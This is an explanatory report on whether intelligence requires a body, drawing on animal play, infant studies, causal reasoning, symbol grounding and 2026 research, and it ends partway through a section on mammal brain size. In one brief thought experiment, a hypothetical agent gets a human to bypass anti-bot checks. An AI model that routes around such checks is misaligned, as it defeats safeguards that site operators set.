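# Does Intelligence Need a Body? The Evidence from Animal Play, Infant Babbling and Machines

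## The claim that intelligence needs a body

Some researchers in robotics, psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) hold that only a system with a body can develop *general intelligence*, the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Having a body, or *embodiment*, means having physical sensors to perceive the world, such as eyes, microphones or skin, and *actuators* to act on it, such as muscles, motors or a voice. On this view, children become intelligent by grabbing, dropping, crawling and making noises, and a machine that has never done anything similar will lack something it cannot get from reading.

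Large language models have made the question pressing. A *large language model* is a neural network that first learns to predict text, now usually learns from images too, and then practises tasks such as answering questions or writing programs. It has no body and never went through a childhood. If the claim is right, there is a limit to what such a model can learn, however much text it is trained on. The claim is about ability and leaves open whether any system, with or without a body, feels anything.

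### The argument in steps

Advocates rarely set the whole argument out at once, but its usual pieces fit together like this:

1. Every general intelligence known so far has had a body.
2. Cleverer animals play more.
3. Human infants explore by moving and babbling before they reason or speak.
4. Animals that grow up without such experience lack abilities that others of their species have.
5. Therefore a system without a body cannot become generally intelligent.

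*Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* (Kunz, Falkner and colleagues, 2024), a study of wild orangutans, uses the ethologist Gordon Burghardt's definition of play. Play is behaviour that an animal repeats, that has no evident immediate use, that differs from the serious version in form, context or timing, and that the animal starts when it is relaxed. The last condition excludes, for instance, the pacing of a stressed animal in a cage. Young orangutans swing twigs, tear off leaves and throw them away, twirl upside down, wrestle and chase. Those not yet weaned spend roughly 15 to 45 per cent of their time playing alone and at most 1.5 per cent playing with others, according to earlier fieldwork that the study cites. Kunz and colleagues also state the link between cleverness and play in its usual scientific form, which is that species with larger brains generally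 play more, and in more complex sequences. They add that empirical support for the many theories of why play evolved is still scarce.

*Babbling* means the varied, repeated sounds that a young animal or child makes before it has mature calls or speech. These sounds have no fixed message. Researchers also use the term *motor babbling* for the varied, exploratory movements from which an infant or a robot learns what its body does.

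Play and babbling both produce *sensorimotor experience*, in which what one senses depends on how one has just moved. A baby who shakes a rattle harder hears a louder noise, but a baby's movements don't change the noise of a rattle in a film. The cycle of acting, sensing the result and choosing the next act is a *perception-action loop*. A program can go through this loop entirely inside a computer, by editing a file, running it, reading the error message and editing the file again. So somebody could accept that intelligence needs a perception-action loop and still deny that it needs a body.

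Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because they describe animals and people while the conclusion covers machines. The argument also needs the premise that only a body can supply whatever moving, playing and babbling supply to an animal. One candidate is *grounding*, the connection between symbols, such as words, and the things they stand for. A child who has burnt a finger has connected the word "hot" to something other than more words. Whether a system could get grounding without acting, and whether grounding would then be enough, is a separate dispute.

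The premises also differ in how strongly they support the claim. Leaving aside AI systems, whose status is in dispute, every general intelligence on record comes from one evolutionary history on one planet. All of them have had bodies, but they have also had cells and parents, and a trait they share, such as having parents, is not necessarily one that a machine needs. Infants move and babble before they speak, but they also cut teeth before they speak in sentences, so the order alone does not show that one causes the other. The link between cleverness and play could mean that play makes animals clever, that clever animals get more out of playing, or that a long childhood leaves time for both. Deprivation experiments come closest to showing a cause, because the experimenter removes an experience and observes the result, but removing movement usually removes other things too.

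### What "needs" can mean

Philosophers and psychologists who debate what movement contributes to perception distinguish three versions of the claim that differ in strength. A child learning to judge distance by eye can illustrate them.

Movement might be *facilitating*, meaning that it helps learning but isn't necessary for it. A child who crawls would learn to judge distance sooner or better, but a child whom adults carried everywhere would still learn to do so eventually. If the same is true of machines, a system without a body would need more data or time but could still learn.

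Movement might instead be *enabling*, that is, causally necessary, in which case a child whom adults carried everywhere would never learn to judge distance. The numbered argument needs a claim this strong, and needs it to hold for machines as well as for children. But a cause can be necessary for only some kinds of learner, because of how they work. A neural network might learn about distance from a billion captioned photographs, which an infant cannot do.

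Movement might instead be *constitutive*, meaning that it is part of the learning itself. On this reading, seeing that a cup is within reach means knowing, in practice, how the view would change if one leaned or stretched, so a learner without that knowledge could not perceive distance. An experiment can distinguish a facilitating role from an enabling one, because a learner who never moves should still learn if movement only facilitates learning, but not if movement enables it. It will struggle to distinguish an enabling role from a constitutive one, because the immobile learner fails in both cases and the disagreement is largely about what perception is.

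Some defenders of the constitutive reading, which seems the least favorable to AI, define activity broadly. They include shifts of attention and the actions of an almost totally paralyzed patient who learns to control a computer through brain signals. Anyone who accepts this definition but denies that a program acting inside a computer is active needs to explain the difference.

On a further reading, the claim is true by definition. If general intelligence includes being able to wash a cup, then a system without a body does not have it, because washing a cup takes something to hold it with. No study of infants or animals could bear on the claim in this sense. People on both sides switch between this reading and the causal ones, often without noticing, so it helps to ask which one each author below means.

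### From Turing to Brooks

The question is about as old as the electronic computer. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, unpublished until 1970, Alan Turing imagined taking a man and replacing his parts one by one with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, controlled by a computer some distance away. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, a 2011 text that he put online in 2025, Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine but rejected it as too slow and impractical. Turing proposed instead to see what could be done with a brain "more or less without a body", and listed five fields to try: games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

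*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) quotes Turing's reservation about one of the five, learning languages, which seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". This early prediction from something like the embodiment claim has not held up, since language models learned languages from text, with no locomotion. A defender of the claim can fairly answer that people with sense organs and locomotion wrote the text, but then it is the learner's teachers who need bodies, not the learner.

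At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1990, Brooks reversed Turing's preference and argued against the symbol system hypothesis, the idea that intelligence consists in operations on symbols. On that approach, a vision system passes a description of the scene (a monkey, a box, some bananas above it) to a reasoning program, which works out a plan. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) objected that the right description depends on the task. A system needs to know about boxes and heights to reach the bananas, but it needs something quite different to decide whether they are rotten. He proposed instead the *physical grounding hypothesis*, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, so its builders must connect it to the world through sensors and actuators. He argued that "the world is its own best model", so a robot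 that can look again has little use for an elaborate internal description.

His robot Allen shows what he had in mind. Its lowest layer of control used sonar to keep the robot away from obstacles, moving or still. A second layer made Allen wander by picking a random direction every ten seconds or so, while the first kept preventing collisions. A third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Allen's behaviour looked purposeful, although no part of the program reasoned over a symbolic description of the room. Allen is good evidence that a machine can move around competently without such a description, but it has no bearing on whether a machine must be able to move around to reason competently.

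Brooks based this claim on evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form only 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve, while reasoning came late and fast. He concluded that language and reasoning come fairly easily to a creature that can already move about, sense its surroundings and keep itself alive. He also considered the opposite conclusion, that symbols were the decisive invention and AI researchers may as well start there, but replied that mobile robots built on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. This is a reasonable answer about robots in 1990 but a weak one about intelligence in general, since evolution could only start with organisms able to feed and reproduce, as any others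 would have left no descendants to develop reasoning.

### The embodiment hypothesis

The *embodiment hypothesis* holds that intelligence emerges when an agent interacts with an environment, "as a result of sensorimotor activity". Many later writers use this wording, which comes from *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, a 2005 paper by the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser. Smith and Gasser drew six lessons from babies for people who build intelligent machines. One is that babies explore in variable, playful and seemingly random ways, and so discover problems that nobody set them, along with solutions.

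Nine-month-old babies are better at getting a toy out from under an opaque box with an opening in one side than from under a transparent one, because when they can see the toy they reach straight for it and hit the wall. Smith and two colleagues gave eight-month-olds buckets to play with at home, opaque for some and transparent for others, and told the parents only to put the buckets in the toy box. A month later, the babies with opaque buckets still failed with transparent boxes, while those with transparent buckets quickly found the opening. Smith and Gasser conclude that the babies had learned through touch what a solid, see-through surface looks like. That is a likely explanation, but the experiment does not establish that the babies had to handle the buckets themselves, because there was no group who only watched somebody else handle the transparent ones.

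The other example is a game in which an experimenter hides a toy at one place several times, lets the baby find it, and then hides it at a second place in full view. Babies of eight to ten months tend to reach for the first place anyway, but they stop making this mistake after twelve months. Individual babies stop at about the time they begin to move around by themselves. When researchers used walkers to make babies mobile three or four months early, the babies succeeded at the game earlier too. Because the researchers manipulated movement, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation. It shows that moving about speeds up one skill. It cannot show that a baby who never moved would keep making the mistake, so it supports the facilitating claim but leaves the enabling one open.

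Smith and Gasser did not think sensorimotor activity fully explained intelligence. They remark that researchers in this tradition had written little about symbols and language, and their last lesson is that learning a language "changes everything" for a child by allowing more abstract distinctions than before. But the babies they describe have spent about a year looking at and grabbing things before they learn language, while a language model starts with language.

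### Indispensable for what?

In June 2022 P. G. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, a robotics researcher at Google, posted an essay called *Embodiment is Indispensable for AGI* on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI. A friend at OpenAI had asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require solving embodied AI, or whether being digital was enough.

Gopalakrishnan grants that the answer depends on the definition of AGI. Some people would accept a machine that does everything a good remote employee does, and such a machine might make scientific breakthroughs without doing anything physical. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that the machine should have to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Gopalakrishnan chose a demanding standard, that the machine be at least as good as a human in every respect. A purely digital system fails that standard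 even if it automates software engineering and runs a laboratory, because it cannot farm, build or deliver anything. Under this definition, the claim that intelligence needs a body is true by definition, and Gopalakrishnan comes close to admitting this in the post, writing, "One needs embodiment to do embodied tasks, that is a tautology."

The post describes the best case for the other side as a system that learned only from images and text, yet could work out the motor commands for any robot at the first attempt and run it at least as well as a human operator with a remote control. Gopalakrishnan doubted that this would happen. Such a system would need recordings of bodies in action, and because it would learn only from what others had done, it would not learn to correct its own mistakes. Skills that robots had learned in simulation also transferred badly to real robots. Tests on robots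 could prove these predictions wrong.

Later advocates mix the two kinds of claim in the same way. *AGI is Not Multimodal*, an essay published in The Gradient in June 2025, predicts that training large networks on text, images and other kinds of data together will not lead, in the near term, to human-level AGI capable of tasks such as sensorimotor reasoning, motion planning and social coordination. Planning how to move is a large part of having a body, so the prediction follows partly from the choice of test. Nobody in this debate thinks that a body is sufficient for intelligence, though it may be necessary. Brooks has become sceptical of many machines that do have bodies. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) does not expect today's humanoid robots to become skilful with their hands, despite the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that investors and technology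 companies are paying to train them.

A reader commenting on Gopalakrishnan's post thought the claim was quite possibly true, since children may learn from so few examples precisely because they can experiment on the world. But the reader added that language models had advanced much further and faster than advocates of embodiment expected. The reader asked what the cheapest experiment would be that could convincingly settle the question, and whether anything would be easier than Waymo, the self-driving car project, which the reader described as the largest robotics experiment anyone had put together.

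A simple experiment would give two learners the same stream of sights and sounds but let only one of them control it. If both did equally well on unfamiliar problems, control would have added nothing beyond the information it brought in. Nobody can do this with human infants for long, but in 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein did something close to it with pairs of kittens, in which one kitten's walking determined what both saw.

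## Why acting might teach what watching cannot

It isn't obvious why walking should teach a kitten anything that riding past the same sights would not. Many robotics researchers assume that acting teaches more than watching. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), for example, defines embodiment partly as gaining knowledge by exploring, handling things and getting feedback rather than by passively taking in data. There are at least five arguments for this view, but most of them support acting, or having several senses, and have less to do with bodies than they first seem to.

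### Cause and effect

Suppose a learner can look into a room with a lamp and a wall switch but cannot go in. Over several weeks, the learner sees that the lamp is on 90 per cent of the time when the switch is up and 10 per cent when it is down. The learner would naturally conclude that the switch controls the lamp but has a slightly unreliable contact.

But perhaps no wire runs from the switch to the lamp, and a hidden timer controls both. The timer spends half its time on a night setting, when it always pushes the switch up and lights the lamp nine times out of ten. It spends the other half on a day setting, when it always pushes the switch down and lights the lamp one time in ten. Both explanations predict the same records, so watching for longer would make the percentages more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

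Now the learner moves the switch by hand. If the switch controls the lamp, the percentages stay the same. If the timer controls the lamp, moving the switch has no effect on it, and the lamp is on half the time whatever the switch's position, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

| How often the lamp is on | Watching, switch up | Watching, switch down | By hand, switch up | By hand, switch down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
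| The switch works the lamp | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| A timer moves both | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Watching is *observation* and forcing the switch is *intervention*. Very few interventions are needed here to tell whether the switch or the timer controls the lamp. Suppose the learner tosses a coin to set the switch up or down, once a day at a random hour for ten days, and counts how often the lamp matches the switch. The learner should expect about nine matches if the switch controls the lamp and about five if the timer does. The chance of nine or more matches if the timer controls the lamp is 11 in 1,024, or roughly 1 per cent.

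The coin is essential because a learner who always put the switch up at nightfall would be following the same clock as the timer. They would find the lamp on most of the time and draw the wrong conclusion again. So acting is not enough by itself, and the choice of action has to be independent of whatever else might affect the result. This may be one advantage of babies' seemingly random movements.

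The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a mathematical theory on this distinction, with three levels that he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining means working out what would have happened if one had acted differently. Bakshi, a lawyer, summarises the main result in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). Information from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one without additional causal assumptions. Bakshi also cites evidence that children as young as two discover causes by handling things to see what happens.

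The qualification about assumptions matters, because somebody who already knows that there is no timer, or anything like it, can infer from the 90 and the 10 alone that the switch works the lamp. Somebody who watches another person toss the coin and move the switch also learns just as much as that person does, as does anyone who later reads an honest note about it. People often write down what they did and what happened, so a learner with only text is not confined to Pearl's lowest level, unlike the learner at the window. The lamp example shows that somebody must intervene, but not that the learner must. Intervening does not require a hand either. A program that changes one line of code and runs it again to see whether the error goes away is doing the same thing as the learner with the switch.

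### Choosing one's own examples

A learner who acts can also decide what to find out next. Imagine a dial that runs from 0 to 1 and a buzzer that sounds whenever the dial is above some unknown point. The learner first sets the dial to 0.5. If the buzzer sounds, the point must be lower, so the learner tries 0.25. If not, the learner tries 0.75. Each trial halves the range where the point could be, so after ten trials the range is 1/1,024 of the dial.

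Another learner has no control over the dial and only sees examples at random settings. The unknown point lies somewhere between the highest silent setting and the lowest one that sounded. We can find the average width of that gap by treating the unknown point as one more random point on the dial. With *n* examples there are then *n* + 1 points, which cut the dial into *n* + 2 pieces with an average length of 1/(*n* + 2). The gap consists of the two pieces on either side of the unknown point, so its average width is 2/(*n* + 2). Narrowing the average gap to 1/1,024 of the dial takes 2,046 examples, compared with ten for the learner who chose the settings.

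Random examples are wasteful because most of them fall where the learner already knows the answer. After 100 of them, the gap is about 2 per cent of the dial, so roughly 98 of the next 100 will teach the learner nothing.

Choosing greatly reduces the number of trials only when one trial can rule out many possibilities. If a toy is hidden in one of 1,024 closed boxes, opening a box shows only what is in that box. A learner who chooses which boxes to open, and never opens one twice, finds the toy after about 512 boxes on average, while one who is shown boxes at random, with repeats, needs about 1,024.

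A bystander who watches the learner turn the dial sees the same ten settings and results, and so also ends up knowing the point to within 1/1,024. The gain came from how the learner chose the examples, and physically turning the dial added nothing. A teacher who knows where the point is can do better still with only two examples, one setting just below it and one just above. Good textbooks do something similar, so a learner who only reads may get better examples than it would have found alone.

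Choosing one's own examples still has some value, because the most useful example depends on what the learner does not yet know. A bystander who already knew that the point was above 0.9 would learn nothing from the trials at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Most of the text that language models train on was written for people, whose gaps in knowledge differ from a model's. This is a reason to let a program pick its own examples, as training methods that reward curiosity do, but a program can do that without a body.

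### Telling one's own movements from the world's

When you turn your head, the image of the room sweeps across your eyes, yet the room seems to stay still. The cells in the eye respond the same way whether your head or the room moved, so the brain must use something else to tell the difference.

The best-known account of how the nervous system handles stimulation caused by the body's own movements is *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("The Reafference Principle"), by the German researchers von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950). Physiologists of the time usually asked how a stimulus produces a movement. In a passage that Hoffmann (2018) quotes, von Holst and Mittelstaedt instead asked what the nervous system does with the stimulation that a movement causes. They called this stimulation *reafference*, and stimulation with an outside cause *exafference*.

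Their main example was a fly. Flies have a reflex that makes them turn along with a moving scene, which helps them to hold a steady course. But when a fly turns left of its own accord, the scene sweeps to the right across its eyes, and the reflex ought to turn it straight back again. This does not happen. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, describe the explanation that von Holst and Mittelstaedt gave, which goes in steps:

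1. The fly's brain sends the command "turn left" to the muscles, and at the same time sends a copy of it, the *efference copy*, to the part of the brain that handles vision.
2. The copy stands for the sweep that the turn should cause, which is a sweep to the right. Call it +1.
3. The fly turns, and its eyes register the actual sweep, also +1.
4. The brain subtracts one from the other. Nothing remains, so the reflex has nothing to respond to. If a gust of wind had also pushed the fly, the extra sweep would have remained, and the fly would have corrected its course.

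Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested this by rotating a fly's head by 180 degrees, so that everything it saw swept the other way. If flies switched off the reflex whenever they chose to move, this should have made little difference. If they instead subtract the expected sweep from the actual one, a left turn now gives −1 minus +1, or −2, as if the world were moving quickly to the left. The reflex should then turn the fly further left, increasing the mismatch. The flies did circle continuously, in whichever direction they had started. In the dark they moved almost normally, according to *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, so the position of the head was not the cause. In the same year Roger Sperry found similar circling in a fish after rotating one of its eyes and covering the other.

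The circling does not prove that flies make such a copy, and Mittelstaedt pointed out a year later that the model did not strictly need one. A reflex that always stays on would also drive a fly in circles if its feedback were reversed. Better evidence came from experiments that kept the animal from moving, so that a command could not produce any sensation. Fukutomi and Carlson describe a restrained cricket in which a nerve cell that responds to moving air was inhibited whenever the nerve to the leg fired in bursts. The leg was not moving, so the inhibition must have come from the command.

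A fixed link between commands and sensations would soon be wrong in an animal that grows, or in a person who puts on new glasses. Richard Held therefore proposed in 1961 that the nervous system stores pairs of commands and the sensations that followed them, and that recent pairs gradually replace old ones. Only an animal that moves itself could learn this way. Held had already asked people to mark the corners of a square while they saw their hands through a prism that shifted everything sideways. They learned to correct for the shift if they moved their own hands, but not if the experimenter moved them. Several other laboratories did not find this difference, and some found that people could adapt without moving, perhaps because they noticed that the hand was not where it looked to be. So it is uncertain whether people need to move themselves to learn even this narrow skill.

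By this argument, the actor still has an advantage over a bystander, who can see the movement but has no access to the command behind it. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* treats reafference, the sensory change caused by one's own movement, as part of perception and not only as a nuisance to subtract. For example, if you move your head 6 centimetres sideways and the direction of a cup shifts by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the cup is about 60 centimetres away (6 ÷ 0.1). Someone who sees the same two views without knowing how far the head moved cannot tell this cup from one twice as large and twice as far away, seen by a head that moved 12 centimetres.

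That person could get around the problem by knowing how big cups usually are. A program could also learn from a log of somebody else's commands and the matching camera images, without sending any commands itself. But it would learn how that particular body works, which is no use to a system without a body. A program that edits a shared document faces an easier version of the problem. It has to distinguish its own changes from other people's, which it can do by keeping a list of what it changed.

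### Senses that correct each other

Smith and Gasser's first lesson from babies is about having several senses at once. When someone turns an apple in one hand, its look and feel change together because the same movement causes both. Each sense can therefore correct the other without a teacher. If a surface looks near but the baby's hand doesn't meet it, the baby learns something about judging distance by sight.

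Transparent things are a good test because they break the usual rule that people can see what they can touch. Birds fly into windows for this reason. The bucket study suggests that babies learn to avoid the same mistake by handling clear containers. The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests, because the study is an unpublished manuscript from 2003, and Smith and Gasser report its result without saying how many babies took part or how often they succeeded.

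In one experiment, adults saw a picture of an object and pressed a button to indicate whether it was a pitcher. They were faster when the "yes" button was on the same side as the pitcher's handle, as though seeing the handle had already prepared the hand to reach. This is good evidence that seeing and reaching are closely linked in adults who have spent decades doing both. It doesn't show that somebody who had never reached for anything would fail to recognise a pitcher.

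Another finding suggests that the senses can correct each other without much action. Four-month-old babies who see two films of bouncing balls look at the one that matches the sound they hear. They do this at about the age they begin to reach, and long before they crawl. A film with a soundtrack contains the same match between sight and sound, so a network could learn it from recordings.

Touch is different because one cannot feel a thing by watching someone else touch it. Of the five arguments, this is the most likely to show that a body can do something nothing else can do as well. But a learner who has read that glass is solid and seen enough captioned photographs of windows may not need to touch one to learn this. That learner would presumably still miss whatever people cannot put into words or pictures, such as how hard to grip an egg.

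### Symbols and the things they stand for

The argument about grounding goes back to a thought experiment in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990). The psychologist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each unknown word leads to more unknown words. Somebody who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. Harnad thought it would be impossible for somebody with no first language, and added in a footnote that access to everything ever written in Chinese would not help.

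Harnad's solution starts from the senses. A learner first stores copies of what horses look like, which allow it to tell one horse from another. From many such copies it extracts the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to them. It does the same for stripes. If it is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise a zebra at first sight. A small stock of words must be tied directly to experience, and the rest can get their meaning from these. Harnad suggested using neural networks to extract the features.

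Harnad's solution supports the claim that intelligence needs a body less than people sometimes assume. It requires sensors, but Harnad explicitly set motor skills aside, though he expected them to matter too. A camera and a network that learns to name what the camera sees would carry out most of the solution without moving anything. Harnad also wrote that grounding was a problem for models of the mind and "not for AI in general", since a machine that does its job does not need symbols with a meaning of their own. He thought grounding might still improve performance. He saw a sign that something was missing in the absurd mistakes programs made, such as not knowing that a telephone is still there after one hangs up and leaves the room. Language models rarely make that kind of mistake now.

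Researchers disagree about whether the grounding problem applies to language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that Harnad aimed it only at systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he expected a solution. They hold that a model trained only on text can, in principle, have internal states that refer to things in the world. Harnad disagreed in 2024. According to Bakshi, he argued that adding images to the training merely replaces the Chinese dictionary with one that has pictures, but he conceded that nobody quite knows how the models do as well as they do.

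### What researchers in 2026 think a machine needs

Two papers appear to contradict each other. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, written after a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that a machine needs a way to interact and a connection between its symbols and something outside them, but not a body.

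This disagreement is partly about what "embodiment" means. Ma and Narayanan use it to mean being present in physical space. Fellous and colleagues also apply it to simulated systems that sense, act and receive feedback from their surroundings, which would include a virtual fly in a virtual room. This report uses "body" to mean a physical body, and neither paper claims that a machine needs one.

They still disagree about systems that have no body even in simulation. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model with files for memory and tools for writing code, which roams the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money. It sells small pieces of software, compares what each method earns, and asks a cooperative human to transfer money or get past checks designed to keep out bots. They collected five published definitions of intelligence and argued that any agent with four properties would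 meet all of them:

- Motivation, which is the ability to rank some states of the world above others. This takes grounding, since symbols alone don't make one state better than another, but people can supply the ranking.
- Prediction, which needs no grounding at all, as language models show.
- An understanding of causes, for which an agent must act and see the results in an environment with consistent rules. The environment can be digital.
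- Learning from experience, which programs have done in games such as chess and Go.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence does not require a body because none of the four items on their list explicitly requires one. They acknowledge that the argument is only as good as the list. It also relies partly on a loose sense of "grounding". Harnad meant a tie to sensory experience, whereas Ma and Narayanan accept human ratings of a model's answers as grounding for its sense of good and bad. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) similarly places meaning much more in the relationship between an agent and its environment than in the body. In the thought experiment, a human helper also does whatever takes a body, although the agent must have all the ideas.

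Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent in a digital environment can be intelligent without physical intuition, the everyday sense of how things fall, tip over and slide. They add that a system could in theory learn this intuition from images and sound, and cite networks that picked up concepts such as gravity from visual material alone. But they concede that learning it this way would be extremely inefficient, and that a body "may be the only tractable way" to do it. They also expect that AI will probably arise first in systems with bodies. If general intelligence covers many kinds of task, including unfamiliar physical ones, their first argument fails and the concession becomes important. A body would then not be needed in principle but might be needed in practice. This is a prediction about efficiency, which experiments with machines can test.

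Bakshi lists 23 things that general intelligence requires, including embodiment, but judges that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent, "goes beyond the available evidence". Bakshi defends a moderate version, in which bodily experience provides ways of thinking that language alone cannot. The evidence for this version is mostly research on how human concepts develop from bodily experience. This research shows where people got their concepts, but it leaves open whether a machine could get the same ones another way.

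Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) want machines to continuously track and regulate their own internal state, as animals do with hunger, temperature and blood sugar. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, which the journal Neuron published in April 2026, they call this internal embodiment and distinguish it from external embodiment, which is interaction with the world. They argue that internal signals differ from sights and sounds because an animal that lets them drift too far will die. AI research, they write, has concentrated mainly on external embodiment, although some work in soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials, has produced machines that sense and regulate their own internal state. Kadambi and colleagues propose giving language models internal variables to keep within limits, and testing how well the models do it.

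They expect such models to be safer as well. Kadambi's reason, as reported in the university news article *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), is that the need to stay alive restrains animals, while today's systems face no built-in consequences for what they do. A study the group cites offers some support, since its artificial agents helped each other only when the researchers had linked their internal states. But the need to stay alive also makes animals fight, steal and resist capture, and it is not clear why a machine would acquire only the gentler behavior.

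The evidence that current models suffer from the lack of a body is weaker. Kadambi and colleagues point to films and pictures in which a few dots mark the joints of a moving person. People see the person immediately, while one model took the dots for a constellation. But they also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was markedly better at this than Gemini 2.0, though still easily confused when the picture was slightly rotated. That improvement did not come from having a body. McNulty adds that the group does not think AI must copy human biology. So they are asking for a few quantities that a program must keep in balance, and a program could have those without a body.

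### The argument from every known case

Fellous and colleagues' main reason for their hypothesis is that the only agents everybody agrees are intelligent have bodies. Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, makes the same point in a statement printed with the paper, but concludes only that it is reasonable to suppose a body may be necessary. Ma and Narayanan reply that staying alive is simply a very hard goal in a complicated environment, and that another hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment might work just as well.

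Every intelligent creature that has evolved has a body, but this is not evidence for or against the idea that intelligence needs one. Evolution works only on things that feed and reproduce, so these creatures would have bodies whether or not intelligence required them.

Counting more species doesn't help, since they inherited their bodies from common ancestors. Bakshi goes further and counts human intelligence as the only known instance of general intelligence, a sample of one. Octopuses, which Fellous and colleagues mention, became clever separately from mammals, but the ancestor they share with mammals also had a body, so they don't test whether intelligence can exist without one. Even independent origins can mislead. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight separately, and all of them flapped their wings. Somebody in 1900 could have concluded from these cases that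 powered flight requires flapping, which aeroplanes soon disproved.

Fellous and colleagues accept that language models may already show *simulated* general intelligence, but suggest that a body may be the key to the *actual* kind. Unless someone can say what an actual general intelligence would do that a simulated one would not, no performance by a machine without a body could count against this hypothesis.

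All animals have bodies, so comparing them cannot show whether intelligence needs one. But species differ in how much they use their bodies to explore, and biologists have compared species' brain sizes with how much they play.

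## Do smarter animals play more? Comparisons across species

It is hard to test whether smarter animals play more, because nobody can give a rat, a crow and a macaque the same intelligence test, and biologists have timed the play of only a few species. Studies that compare species therefore use indirect measures, usually a rough score for play and brain size for intelligence. They also have to account for similarities between related species.

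### Scoring play and measuring brains

Researchers usually score play from published descriptions of each species. In *Evolving a Playful Brain*, Pellis and Iwaniuk (2004) rated play fighting and running play in about two dozen kinds of rodent from 1 to 3. For play fighting, a rodent that often wrestles, rolling over its partner in close contact, got a 3, one that competes body to body without prolonged wrestling got a 2, and one that does not wrestle got a 1. For running play, a 3 meant runs with rapid turns and twists of the head and body. Golden hamsters got 3 for play fighting and 1 for running play, while mice got the reverse.

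Rodent species with more complex play fighting tended to have simpler running play, and this remained true after Pellis and Iwaniuk accounted for how closely the species were related. So it makes little sense to call a rodent species playful in general, because its rank depends on which kind of play the researcher counts.

Most studies use *relative brain size*, which is brain size adjusted for body size, as a stand-in for intelligence. A cow has a bigger brain than a monkey mainly because it is a bigger animal. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, a review of 44 comparative studies, researchers also use the ratio of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) to the rest of the brain, and sometimes plain volume.

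Brain size is a reasonable but loose stand-in for intelligence. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) cites comparisons in which larger-brained species learned better, controlled their impulses better and more often found new ways of getting food. But brain size also depends on things that have little to do with intelligence in the ordinary sense. Fish that sense electric fields need brain tissue to process the signals, and among lizards brain size is correlated with the number of legs.

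### When ten species count as one

Suppose an island has twenty bird species, all about the same weight. Ten are cockatoos with 12-gram brains, and all ten play. The other ten are pigeons with 2-gram brains, and none of them play. If someone assigned ten "plays" labels at random among the twenty species, there would be a 1 in 184,756 chance that they would all land on the large-brained species. This looks like strong evidence that larger brains and play go together.

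But suppose that all ten cockatoos inherited both their large brains and their play from one ancestor, and that the pigeons descend from an ancestor with neither trait. Then brain size and play each diverged only once, long ago, and the other nine cockatoos add no further evidence that the two are linked. The cockatoos also inherited a crest, which predicts play in this comparison as well as a large brain does.

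The usual remedy is a method called *independent contrasts*, which Joseph Felsenstein published in 1985. The researcher goes to each fork in the family tree and checks whether the branch with the larger brain is also the more playful one, rather than comparing species with each other directly. The island's twenty species give nineteen forks. Eighteen of these lie within the cockatoos or within the pigeons, where neither trait differs, so they are uninformative. Only the fork between the two families has a difference in both traits, and the larger-brained branch would also be the more playful one by chance half the time. If ten separate forks had each produced a larger-brained, more playful branch, that would be good evidence, since chance would do this once in 1,024 times.

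The correction can change a result completely. Pellis and Iwaniuk compared twelve species of rodent and found that those that launched more playful attacks also defended themselves in more complex ways. The correlation was high, at 0.785 on a scale from −1 to 1. But three of the twelve species were voles of a single genus, and the correlation disappeared when Pellis and Iwaniuk took the family tree into account. They concluded that attack and defence had evolved separately. With so few species, the corrected test could have missed a real but modest link, and nearly all the studies below have the same weakness.

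### Mammals

Iwaniuk, Nelson and Pellis (2001), in *Do big-brained animals play more?*, used independent contrasts to compare mammals, first across 15 orders (large divisions such as rodents and primates). Orders with larger brains had more playful species, and their play was more complex. Within individual orders, they found no significant link between brain size and play among rodents or among primates, and inconsistent results among marsupials.

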